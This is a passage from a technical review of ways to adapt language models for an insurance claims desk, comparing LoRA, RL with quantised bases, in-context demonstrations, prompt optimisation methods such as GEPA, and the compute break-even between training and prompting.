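| LoRA, NVFP4 base with added noise | 83.7% | 90.8% |

The team argues that rounding errors help RL by flattening the model's next-token probabilities, which makes the rollouts more varied and gives training more behaviour to choose from. The method in the last row adds random noise that shrinks during training.

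The evidence for a benefit is weaker on BigMath, a harder dataset. Without the added noise, LoRA on an NVFP4 base was 1.3 points ahead of 16-bit LoRA at 7 billion parameters, 0.3 ahead at 14 billion and 0.8 behind at 32 billion. These are averages over four tests, three of which have only 30 or 40 questions, so the differences may be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that RL on a 4-bit base loses little accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from RL training, supports this, reporting that LoRA on an NF4 base matched 16-bit LoRA on five benchmarks with a 32-billion-parameter model.

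The same book also reports that its serving software converted NVFP4 weights back to 16 bits when loading them on an H100 GPU, which cancelled the memory saving. *QeRL* used the same type of GPU with different software and kept the saving.

Quantising a model after training is riskier than training it in quantised form. In *QATFactory* (2026), Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 52.1% on five mathematics benchmarks after 16-bit RL, but rounding the trained model to NVFP4 reduced the average to 48.1%. Using NVFP4 during RL gave 50.8%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss, and each training step took 19% less time.

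Small losses in accuracy can add up when a decision has many parts. An *InsClaimBench* file has about 23 rules, so a fall in accuracy per rule from 95.5% to 93.5% would cut the share of files with no mistakes from 35% to 21%, if errors are independent. The desk should therefore test the quantised model it will deploy, on whole files.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate in each setup. In SFT on small and medium datasets, LoRA reached the same loss as full fine-tuning in the same number of steps. This depended on several conditions:

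- **Layers.** LoRA worked best with adapters on all layers, especially the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse, even with the same number of trained weights.
- **Learning rate.** The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A fit to 14 models gave a factor of 9.8. For runs of under about 100 steps, early evidence favoured a factor of 15. The lab has no adequate theory of why.
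- **Batch size.** On a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help.
- **Capacity.** The adapter needs enough weights to hold what the dataset teaches. An adapter that runs out of capacity keeps learning, but more slowly.

A rough calculation shows when an adapter's capacity matters. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per weight, so a rank-16 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model can hold about 87 million bits. Memorising a typical text dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. The desk's 10,000 decisions, at 50 tokens each, would therefore take at most about 0.5 million bits, far below the limit. 400,000 worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each could take 2 billion bits, far above it. Both figures overstate what training needs, because a useful model can learn patterns without memorising every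 answer.

RL needs even less capacity, since a final reward provides about one bit per rollout. In one of the lab's experiments, 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts per problem supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights, and in these experiments rank-1 adapters performed as well as full fine-tuning.

The learning rate can easily distort a comparison of fine-tuning methods. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA on a narrow decision, whether a prompt is safe. The model is an encoder, which here labels text instead of writing it. Over 15 runs per method, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. The experimenters had fixed both learning rates in advance, and both turned out to be four times too high. This lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points but full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, so it could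 explain the whole gap. The best rates for the two methods still differed by a factor of ten.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also cites evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate. In RL, however, Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA worked over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning.

### Conflicting results under reinforcement learning

LoRA has performed worse than full fine-tuning in other RL experiments, and in some it failed completely. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 12 adapter methods, mainly on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. LoRA averaged 42.5% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for full fine-tuning. Rank-1 LoRA scored 40.5%, no better than the untrained model. DoRA, which trains the size and direction of each matrix column separately, scored highest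 at 46.6%.

All of these methods used the same learning rate. If the best rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning differ by a factor of ten, one rate cannot suit both, and the additional tests of LoRA tried only lower rates. The reported averages are also puzzling because they do not match the plain averages of the six benchmark scores, which are 36.6% for both LoRA and the untrained model, 38.8% for full fine-tuning and 40.6% for DoRA. The order is the same, but LoRA's apparent gain from training disappears. On a 7-billion-parameter model, LoRA scored 54.8% and DoRA 55.0%, with no result for full fine-tuning.

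Kazakov and Javat trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on very hard mathematics problems and found that LoRA collapsed at high ranks. It scored between 76% and 79% at ranks 1 to 32 and 73% at rank 64, then fell to 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Larger batches did not help, and rank 256 failed again with a second random seed. DoRA did not collapse, but they tested it only up to rank 64.

| RL experiment | Model | Learning rate | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
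|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base | Best rate for each setup | Equal to full, even at rank 1 | Equal to LoRA |
| Yin and colleagues | 1.5B model already trained to reason | 0.00001 for every method | 42.5% at rank 32 | 44.9% |
| Kazakov and Javat | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.00001 for every rank | 79.3% at rank 1, 2.3% at rank 256 | 77.3% |

Thinking Machines Lab had trained the same Qwen model on problems from the same source, with the same α, and seen no collapse at high ranks. But it chose the best learning rate for each rank and held that rate constant during training. Kazakov and Javat trained for one pass on only the 5,399 hardest problems and lowered the learning rate during training, because a constant rate made every method collapse in their setup. They acknowledge that tuning each rank separately could change the point at which training collapses.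 High ranks may therefore work, but over a narrower range of settings. Low ranks did at least as well in both sets of experiments, so there is little reason to use high ranks for RL.

In Kazakov and Javat's setup, full fine-tuning scored between 64% and 78% over three random seeds, and DoRA between 62% and 84%, so a two-point difference between methods is weak evidence that one is better. *QeRL* provides somewhat better evidence that LoRA can underperform full fine-tuning, since 16-bit LoRA scored lower in all five comparisons, by 1.6 to 8.3 points.

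In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) found GRPO with LoRA unstable in preliminary experiments. The main experiments used a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Korman gives no data or LoRA settings for the unstable runs, so it is unclear whether LoRA or the learning rate caused the instability.

### Intruder dimensions

Two models with the same score on a task can differ internally. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple components, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a strength called its singular value. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the strongest components before and after training. LoRA often introduced strong components, called intruder dimensions, whose directions were nearly perpendicular to every original one. In LLaMA2-7B models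 tuned for mathematics or programming, intruder dimensions appeared at LoRA ranks up to 256, but full fine-tuning produced almost none.

These intruder components damaged the model's earlier abilities and contributed little to the new task. In a mathematics model with a rank-256 adapter, the researchers reduced the top intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This lowered accuracy on the new task by 0.1% and removed a third of the damage to general language modelling. Weakening the model's original components of similar strength made the damage worse, so the improvement was specific to the intruders.

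LoRA usually still forgot less than full fine-tuning. At high learning rates it forgot more, and these rates produced more intruder dimensions without improving accuracy on the new task. LoRA also lost earlier skills faster than full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks, when the researchers trained RoBERTa, a small encoder, on six tasks in succession and merged each adapter into the weights before starting the next task.

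This is compatible with Thinking Machines Lab's results, which mostly concern performance on material similar to the training data. For the claims desk, it is a reason to train each new adapter from the original base model, because merging a motor adapter, then a property adapter, then next year's update into the same weights would repeat the conditions in which LoRA did worst.

### What small models can do

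Training can make up for at least a twofold difference in model size. In the *QeRL* experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 84.4% on GSM8K after full RL training, while an untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 76.3%. On the harder tests, a trained 14-billion-parameter model averaged 43.3%, compared with 39.7% for an untrained 32-billion-parameter model.

These comparisons are of limited use to an insurer because they concern mathematics and their largest model is much smaller than the frontier models that the desk could prompt. A small tuned model would have to beat the 74% to 80% that unadapted general models scored on payout decisions in *InsClaimBench*, which did not test a small tuned model.

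Small models can be very cheap to train. *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA and a GRPO-style algorithm to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two GPUs that rented for about $1 an hour each. The best version averaged 50.6% on six mathematics and science benchmarks, against 41.6% for a fully trained model built from the same base and data. Producing and evaluating that version cost $9.

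The $9 covers only the best saved version of the model. Training and evaluating all the versions saved during that run cost $31, and all the experiments together cost $798. The $9 also excludes the cost of the earlier distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, through which the starting model learned to reason. Some of the scores are also noisy. The reported 43.3% on AIME 2024 is 13 correct answers out of 30.

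### Where small models still fail

Small models can still fail on many problems after RL. Korman trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO until it stopped improving on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression with a given result. On a fresh set of puzzles, the model failed all 32 attempts at 17% of them, so further GRPO had almost no successful rollouts to learn from on those puzzles.

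Korman's remedy was a second model that reads the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. It produced usable reasoning for 30% of those unsolved puzzles. Training on such reasoning raised first-attempt success on hard puzzles from 8% to 19%, although continued GRPO on the fresh set reached 23%. The claims desk could try the same approach, since it knows the outcomes of its settled files.

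The choice of starting model can matter more than its size or the type of adapter. On the hard problems where Qwen3-8B reached about 80%, Kazakov and Javat could not get Llama-3.1-8B or Apertus 8B above 4% with any adapter. A model that succeeds in one domain may also do poorly in another. On Enigmata, a set of logic puzzles, Qwen3-8B scored only 12% to 21% after training on similar puzzles.

Small models also hold fewer facts. At 2 bits per weight, a 1.5-billion-parameter model can store at most 3 billion bits, compared with 16 billion for an 8-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends less on model size than knowledge does, and that RL with LoRA mainly teaches a model how to lay out its reasoning. A small model might then apply an exclusion correctly when the policy terms are in the claim file, but miss that a drug on a medical bill points to an illness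 the customer had before buying the policy.

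## How demonstrations, retrieved cases and rewritten prompts adapt a fixed model

If a model does not know that a certain drug points to an existing illness, the insurer can add that fact to the context. The insurer can also add worked cases, old cases retrieved for each new file, or instructions that a program has improved by trial and error.

### Worked cases in the context

A demonstration is an input paired with a good answer, as in supervised fine-tuning. It can show the model how to format its answer and which claims the desk pays or investigates. A few-shot prompt contains a few demonstrations, and a many-shot prompt contains hundreds or thousands. Many-shot prompts became possible only when context windows grew. GPT-3 could read 2,048 tokens, or about one claim file, whereas a window of a million tokens holds almost 500 files. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning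 via Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that early many-shot experiments found substantial gains over few-shot prompts on various tasks. Those experiments usually used the same randomly chosen demonstrations for every input.

The gains flatten as the number of demonstrations grows. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), a study of predictions from tabular data, going from 8 to 512 demonstrations improved o3-mini's accuracy by about 1.8% and GPT-5-mini's by about 4.7%, though o3-mini's accuracy fell between 64 and 512. A model with extra training on prompts full of examples gained over 15%, so part of the limit came from how the general models had learned to use long prompts. Newer models may do better.

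In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), performance rose with the first examples and then declined, dropping sharply beyond 900. Three demonstrations did as well as fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, but fine-tuning kept improving as the data grew.

Repetition among the examples probably explains some of the flattening. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) cites earlier work in which a subset of influential examples often produced the gains. At the desk, a fiftieth example of a rear-end collision adds 2,000 tokens but little information beyond the first ten.

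Demonstrations can also make a model less accurate. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave three models of roughly 8 billion parameters three randomly chosen worked solutions each. On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised Gemma 4's score from 67.7% to 77.9% but lowered Ministral 3's from 87.5% to 68.1%. When they retrieved solutions to similar problems instead, Ministral's score fell to 26.5%. They suspect the length of the demonstrations caused the decline.

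### Retrieving cases

A retrieval system chooses different demonstrations for each input. An encoder model turns every old file into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and does the same with the new file. The system then compares the vectors, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The system puts the files with the highest values into the context.

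Choosing each case separately can produce near-duplicates. For a stolen car that the owner reported late, the two most similar files may both be ordinary thefts. A set-selection method looks for cases that together cover the new one, so it might pick one theft and one late report. Cases with similar wording may also require different reasoning. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* reports that retrieval by similarity fails on reasoning tasks, where a useful example may be solved by the same method as the new problem but worded differently.

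In sequential tasks, the relevant cases change as the task goes on. The agents in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) retrieve whole past attempts when they plan, then search those attempts for moments that resemble the current one. A warehouse model could likewise retrieve a past 26-week run at the start. When a shelf is nearly empty in week five, it could then retrieve the weeks in which an earlier run had the same shortage.

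### Agents that read earlier attempts

In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) measured how much such retrieval helps on AppWorld. In this benchmark, an agent writes code to operate nine simulated apps, including ones for email, payments and shopping, and unit tests check the outcome. GPT-4o produced its own demonstrations by attempting the training tasks repeatedly, with its earlier successes as examples, until it had solved 141 of them. The table shows its results on 168 new tasks.

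| Past attempts in the context | Tasks solved | Tasks solved in several runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 22.0% | 21.9 |
| One handwritten example, the same for every task | 50.6% | 40.5% | 14.6 |
| One, chosen at random | 58.9% | 43.5% | 14.8 |
| One, the most similar by cosine | 64.0% | 57.1% | 13.4 |
| Two, chosen as a set | 65.8% | 61.3% | 11.5 |

A random example accounts for 23.8 of the 30.7 points gained between the first and last rows, so most of the gain came from seeing any successful attempt. Relevance mattered more for reliability. Replacing the random example with the most similar one raised the share of tasks solved in several runs by 13.6 points. Adding a second example raised the cost per task by 40% but brought little further improvement.

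Gupta and colleagues compared these results with 11 published agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen-2.5-32B. GPT-4o with two retrieved attempts beat ten of them, including one trained with GRPO that solved 58.0% of the tasks. The best agent, trained with an RL algorithm called LOOP, solved 71.3%. On a harder set with unfamiliar apps, GPT-4o solved 38.7%, and three trained agents did better, including the LOOP agent, which solved 45.7%. Prompting came close to training, but GPT-4o is a different and more expensive model than Qwen-2.5-32B, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either method.

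### Searching for better instructions

With demonstrations, the model has to infer the rule from examples. Prompt optimisation tries to write the rule down. Agrawal and colleagues' GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, does this with a model that reads failed attempts and edits the prompt:

1. The program divides the labelled tasks into a feedback set and a validation set. It puts the starting prompt into a pool and scores it on every validation task.
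2. It picks one prompt from the pool as the parent.
3. It runs the parent on a minibatch of three feedback tasks and saves the traces, which include the model's reasoning, tool calls and answers.
4. A feedback function gives each attempt a score and a written comment, such as an error message or a list of unmet requirements.
5. A reflecting model reads the prompt, traces, scores and comments, and writes a revised prompt.
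6. The program runs the revised prompt on the same three tasks. If the score improves, the revision joins the pool and the program scores it on the whole validation set. Otherwise the program discards it.
7. When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the highest validation average.

In a system that chains several model calls, each pass revises the prompt for one of them.

Suppose the claims desk starts with the prompt "Read the claim file and the policy terms, then answer pay, refuse or investigate." The first minibatch contains a hail-damaged roof, a staged collision and a stolen car that the owner reported nine days late. The model correctly answers "pay" for the roof. It also answers "pay" for the collision, and the feedback reads, "Wrong. The repair estimate is dated two days before the accident." It answers "refuse" for the theft, and the feedback reads, "Wrong. The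 customer was in hospital, and the terms excuse a late report for good cause."

The reflecting model might add two instructions:

- Compare the dates of the estimate, the accident and the report. If the estimate is older than the accident, choose investigate.
- Before you refuse a claim for late reporting, check whether the terms excuse the delay.

If the model now decides all three files correctly, the revision joins the pool.

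Three files are a weak test, however. If a revision has no effect and the model has an independent 70% chance of deciding each file correctly on every run, the revision will still beat its parent by luck about a third of the time. The validation set guards against this but takes many more rollouts. With 100 validation files, this revision takes 106 rollouts, only six of them on the minibatch.

### Choosing the parent

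Always revising the prompt with the best average can trap the search, because a prompt with a lower average may contain a rule that the leader lacks. GEPA therefore looks at each validation task separately. In this example, 1 marks a correct decision:

| Prompt | Staged collision | Late report | Hire-car charge | Hail damage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
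| With a date check | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| With a note on exclusions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The prompt with the date check does at least as well as the original on every file and better on one, so it dominates the original. GEPA therefore drops the original from the possible parents. The two remaining prompts form the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. GEPA picks a parent from this set at random, and each prompt's chance is proportional to the number of files on which it has the top score. The prompt with the date check has the top score on three files and the prompt with the note on exclusions on two, so their chances are 60% and 40%.

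This rule raised Qwen3-8B's scores on four tasks by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the four best prompts.

### GEPA against GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks. HotpotQA and HoVer require the model to find several documents and combine information from them. IFBench tests whether the model obeys detailed instructions, and PUPA tests whether it can use an outside model without revealing private information. The other two are mathematics tests. Both methods used Qwen3-8B on every task, with 24,000 rollouts per task for GRPO.

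| Task | Unadapted | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average gain | | 3.68 | 9.62 | 3,936 on average |

GEPA gained more on average than GRPO with about a sixth of the rollouts. Nearly all of its lead came from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks its lead averaged only 0.7 points, and GRPO was 6 points ahead on AIME-2025. GEPA's lead on LiveBench-Math was equivalent to less than one question.

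HotpotQA and HoVer were also the tasks where the written feedback was most specific. After each search step, it listed the documents the system still had to find, whereas GRPO received a single number for the whole rollout. The experiment therefore compares two combinations, text feedback with prompt search and scores with weight updates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point by distinguishing between the behaviours a method can produce, how efficiently it searches for them and how much information its feedback contains. It also cites a comparison by Chang and Chen in which GRPO did better on some tasks.

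The main experiment used GRPO to train a LoRA adapter, but the adapter is unlikely to explain the gap. It covered all layers at rank 16, and its learning rate was ten times the one for full fine-tuning, in line with what Thinking Machines Lab found to work. Full fine-tuning showed a similar gap, though it was tested only on a two-step version of HoVer.

The amount of training is a more serious concern. GRPO's 24,000 rollouts are about a quarter of the standard run in the distillation experiments by Liu and colleagues. The setup also accumulated gradients over 20 steps before each update. If those steps are counted the same way as the run's 500 training steps, the weights were updated only 25 times. GRPO's gain of only one point on HotpotQA may therefore reflect too little training more than a limit of RL.

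The paper also counts rollouts differently for GEPA and GRPO. Its headline figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts matches a comparison of GRPO's 24,000 with the 678 that GEPA had used when it found its best IFBench prompt, which leaves out the rest of GEPA's search. However, GEPA's totals include validation runs, which made up most of its budget, while GRPO's total excludes them. GEPA needed between 79 and 737 rollouts on training tasks to reach its best prompts.

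The difference between GRPO and GEPA is larger in FLOPs than in rollouts. GRPO with LoRA and a reference model takes about 10N FLOPs per generated token, where N is the number of model parameters, and a GEPA rollout takes 2N. If the rollouts were equally long, GRPO used about 30 times as much compute, not counting GEPA's longer prompts and the tokens from its reflecting model.

### A simpler search

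GEPA's pool of candidates may be unnecessary. *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a single agent called ReAPO. The agent runs the current prompt on the training tasks, inspects the worst failures, edits the prompt and tries again, usually for five rounds. It then returns the version that scored best on the training tasks, without using a validation set.

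With GPT-4.1 Mini in both roles, ReAPO and GEPA performed about equally on five of the same six tasks, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. On the sixth, PUPA, GEPA scored 93.0% and ReAPO 91.4%. ReAPO used between 2.5 and 7.8 times fewer rollouts, and its total API cost was $17.40, compared with $64.50 for GEPA. The intervals come from testing the same prompts five times, so they do not measure how much the results would vary across repeated searches.

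The researchers work for UiPath, which sells business agents, and they also tested the two methods on five business tasks. In these tests, GPT-5 both did the tasks and revised the prompts, and the methods had similar rollout budgets.

| Task | Unadapted | GEPA | ReAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claim history | 57.3% | 90.3% | 80.2% |
| Meeting management | 44.0% | 70.0% | 85.9% |
| Product questions | 83.7% | 73.3% | 92.6% |
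| Customer support | 75.5% | 75.5% | 75.5% |

ReAPO also scored 4.1 points higher on the fifth task, database queries. In customer support, every prompt revision disrupted the agent's use of its tools, so both methods returned the original prompt.

The insurance task, in which the agent looks up claims and recommends whether to appeal, is the closest to the claims desk's work. ReAPO lost on this task because an early revision told the agent to answer in plain text instead of using the submission tool, so some answers received no score. Every later version kept the mistake. GEPA can recover from such an error by going back to another candidate prompt. The desk could get much of the same protection by checking the output format after each edit.

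### Lessons instead of gradients

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), from a team at Tencent, describes a method that replaces the numerical advantages GRPO computes from a group of rollouts with a short written lesson. The model attempts a task several times and a checker scores the attempts. The same model summarises each attempt, compares the good ones with the bad ones and writes the lesson. It then adds, changes or deletes entries in a library of lessons, and the whole library goes into the context for the next attempts.

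For the staged accident, Training-Free GRPO might record "Check whether the repair estimate is older than the accident." Like GRPO, it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score.

The team made three passes over 100 mathematics problems, with five attempts per problem in each pass, for a total of 1,500 rollouts. All the models below could run code. Other groups built the two RL-trained models, ReTool and AFM, from Qwen2.5-32B.

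| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Cost of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, 671B | 80.0% | 67.9% | None |
| The same with lessons | 82.7% | 73.3% | $18 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.1% | 19.5% | None |
| The same with lessons | 33.5% | 25.4% | $4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.6% | 23.1% | None |
| ReTool, RL-trained | 67.0% | 49.3% | About $10,000 |
| AFM, RL-trained | 66.7% | 59.8% | About $10,000 |

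The team concludes that guiding a strong frozen model is more effective and efficient than fine-tuning a weaker one. But DeepSeek scored higher than both trained models before it had any lessons, so its lead reflects the choice of model more than the method. The 32-billion-parameter models allow a fairer comparison because they began with similar scores. On AIME 2024, lessons added 4.4 points, while ReTool's training added 37.4. The $18 also excludes the cost of running a 671-billion-parameter model on every later question.

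The lessons had some effect of their own, since an equal number of tips that DeepSeek wrote without attempting the problems slightly lowered its scores. Attempting each problem once instead of five times cut the gain on AIME 2025 from 5.4 points to 1.4, and withholding the correct answers cut it to 1.0. On WebWalkerQA, a web-search task, lessons raised DeepSeek's score from 63.2% to 67.8%, but on a subset of the same task they lowered QwQ-32B's from 27.5% to 25.5%.

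### When the search finds little

Independent tests have found smaller gains than the original papers reported. In the context-engineering benchmark mentioned above, Zhang and colleagues tested GEPA, Training-Free GRPO and ACE (which keeps a growing list of tips) on five tasks with three models. For each task and model, they compared the best method with the better of two simple baselines, which prompted the model with either a request to reason step by step or three worked solutions. The best method was significantly ahead in only 5 of the 15 cases. In two of those five, both on IFBench, GEPA was already ahead before its search began because of its initial template, and the search changed the score by −1.2 points in one case and +0.8 in the other.

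With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, GEPA scored 32.8%, below the 38.0% for step-by-step reasoning. By contrast, GEPA gained 20 points in the original experiment, which optimised a multi-step search system with feedback on missing documents.

Much of the improvement in the benchmark came from better formatting. Ministral gave correct but wordy answers that the automatic scorer rejected, and the optimised context made its answers shorter. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a similar case, in which GEPA raised a DeepSeek reasoning model's score on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt instructed the model to give only the final answer in the expected notation, which also cut the average output from 1,104 tokens to 727. These gains matter if another program has to read the answer, but a desk that already restricts the output to three words would not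 get them.

The benchmark also showed larger gains where a model's failures resembled one another. Zhang and colleagues had a language model describe the cause of each failure, measured how varied the descriptions were, and found a correlation of −0.5 between variety and gain. An insurance claims model that keeps overlooking dates needs only one extra instruction, but if it misreads a different exclusion in every file, it may need more rules than the search can find. In *p1* (2026), GEPA likewise left small models close to their original scores on mixed reasoning problems, and its prompts seemed overfitted to the training tasks.

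### What a fixed model needs

Prompt search requires a model that can work out why an attempt failed. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) tested this skill by asking models to write a prompt for another model after reading ten of its attempts. On JustLogic, a logic benchmark, the unadapted model scored 48.4%. A single prompt from GPT-5.6-Sol raised this to 59.6% on average. Prompt search with GEPA, using GPT-5.6-Sol as the reflecting model, reached 65.5%, about 6 points higher. Models usually gained under 3 points from revising their own prompts.

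Training can also improve a model's skill at diagnosis. Singhal and colleagues used GRPO to train a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts, and its prompts beat those from GPT-5.6-Sol and GEPA on two of three benchmarks. Using a larger reflecting model is less dependable. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, increasing its size from 8 to 32 billion parameters usually helped on IFBench but sometimes hurt on mathematics.

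A weak reflecting model depends heavily on informative feedback. When Dumitrescu and colleagues gave ReAPO only the overall score after each round, GPT-4.1 Mini found no better prompt for HotpotQA, and the result fell from 68.5% with full feedback to 39.3%. GPT-5 lost only 1.4 points, possibly because its training had already covered what a good prompt for this public benchmark looks like. On the less familiar meeting task, GPT-5 also needed detailed feedback. Its prompt scored 71.1% with full feedback but only 36.1% with scores alone, which was below the original prompt's 51.4%.

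The choice of examples shown to the reflecting model also affects the result, and no choice is best for every task. *What Should the Reflector See* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compared nine ways of informing the reflecting model, using Qwen3.5-9B on five tasks. Showing it only failures gave the largest average gain, 8.0 points, compared with 1.4 points for showing no examples. However, most of the 8.0-point gain came from one mathematics test, and scores on graduate-level science questions fell by 3.1 points. The starting prompt can matter even more. In *Reflection in the Dark* (2026), GEPA started from a defective prompt for school mathematics and reduced accuracy from 23.8% to 13.5%, while a method that tested several explanations for the failures and sometimes restarted reached 87.6%.

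Some of the claims desk's files contain good material for feedback. An investigator's report describes what was suspicious, and a successful challenge to a refusal shows which term the desk misread. The file for a claim paid without dispute has only an amount and a date. The desk could ask its adjusters to write a sentence or two about a few hundred files, which is far less work than labelling enough data for training.

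Finally, the material used to adapt the model has to fit in its context. Instructions are short; GEPA's prompts were up to nine times shorter than those of MIPROv2, an older optimiser that also includes demonstrations. Records of an agent's past attempts are much longer. On AppWorld, each record included in the context added roughly 100,000 tokens to the total the model processed over a task, because the agent reprocesses its whole context at every step.

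## Compute costs and the break-even number of decisions

A model has to process its prompt again for every decision, whereas training uses most of its compute up front. Training can therefore use more compute than prompting over a thousand decisions but less over a million.

### The formula and a worked example

Suppose a prompt search costs S, and each decision with the resulting prompt costs p. Training costs T, and each decision with the trained model costs t. After n decisions the totals are S + np and T + nt, and they are equal at

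n* = (T − S) / (p − t)

This is the break-even volume. The four costs must share a unit, such as FLOPs, euros or hours. If the trained model costs as much per decision as the prompted one, training never breaks even. The same formula applies when the up-front cost is on the in-context side. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) uses it for a cheap model that reads demonstrations from an expensive teacher, where the savings from cheaper decisions have to offset the cost of collecting the demonstrations.

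In this example, an 8-billion-parameter model has a prompt containing 7,500 tokens of instructions and old cases that a tuned model would not need. At 2N FLOPs per token, where N is the number of parameters, these tokens add 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs to every decision. The rollout counts below come from the comparison of GEPA with GRPO, and each rollout has 2,000 tokens.

| One-time cost | Tokens | FLOPs per token | Total FLOPs | Break-even volume |
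|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 24,000 rollouts | 48 million | 10N | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 31,000 decisions |
| SFT, 5,000 cases, three passes | 30 million | 6N | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 11,000 decisions |
| Prompt search, 3,936 rollouts | 7.9 million | 2N | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | |

At 10,000 claims a year, the desk would need about three years to recover the compute for GRPO and 13 months for SFT.

The example assumes that both routes reach the same accuracy and write answers of the same length. Its GRPO figure counts only generated tokens. Processing a 2,000-token claim file with every rollout as well would roughly double it. The example also ignores the part of attention compute that grows with length. Including it raises the compute for the extra tokens to about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs and lowers both break-even volumes by a quarter. Training with LoRA would lower them to about 25,000 and 7,000 decisions.

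The break-even volume depends most on prompt length. If the tuned model saves only 1,000 tokens, the volume rises to 232,000 decisions for GRPO and 82,000 for SFT. It is therefore worth checking whether a long prompt is needed. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average score from 61.4% to 66.2%, but adding automatically chosen demonstrations and instructions raised it only to 66.3%.

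### Prompt caching

A server can avoid much of the repeated work on a fixed prompt. For every token, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers, called the key and the value, which are used in processing later tokens. In a model that generates text from left to right, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. So if a thousand requests begin with the same 7,500 tokens, the server can compute the keys and values for those tokens once, then store and reuse them.

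If caching saves 90% of the extra computation, in-context adaptation still uses 1.2 × 10¹³ more FLOPs per decision than a post-trained model. The break-even number of decisions then rises tenfold, to 310,000 for GRPO and 110,000 for SFT.

Caching works only when the beginning of a prompt matches an earlier prompt token for token. The desk can therefore reuse more of the prompt if it puts its instructions and fixed examples first and the claim file last. Retrieved cases differ from file to file, so the server usually has to process them each time. Stored keys and values take up memory, and servers delete them after a while, so a desk that receives one claim an hour may get little benefit.

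The effect on an actual bill can be smaller than tenfold. In *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA with a cheap model answering the questions and a strong model revising the prompt, then used the finished prompt on a more expensive target model. The search cost between 5.6 and 54 times less than one run entirely on the target model, and the prompts did at least as well in 36 of 48 comparisons.

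However, some of these prompts were longer. On HotpotQA with Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheap search saved $34.78, but its prompt used 840 more input tokens and 16 more output tokens per question. The cost of these extra tokens would cancel the saving after 49,665 questions, or after 276,563 if cached input cost a tenth of the normal price. Caching raised the break-even volume only 5.6-fold because it did not discount output tokens, which cost five times as much as input tokens at the normal price.

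In another of their tests, which used Gemini 3.5 Flash on a mathematics benchmark, caching lowered the break-even volume from 137,440 questions to 48,397. The cheap search had produced a prompt that used 857 fewer input tokens but 213 more output tokens, and caching reduced the savings from the shorter input.

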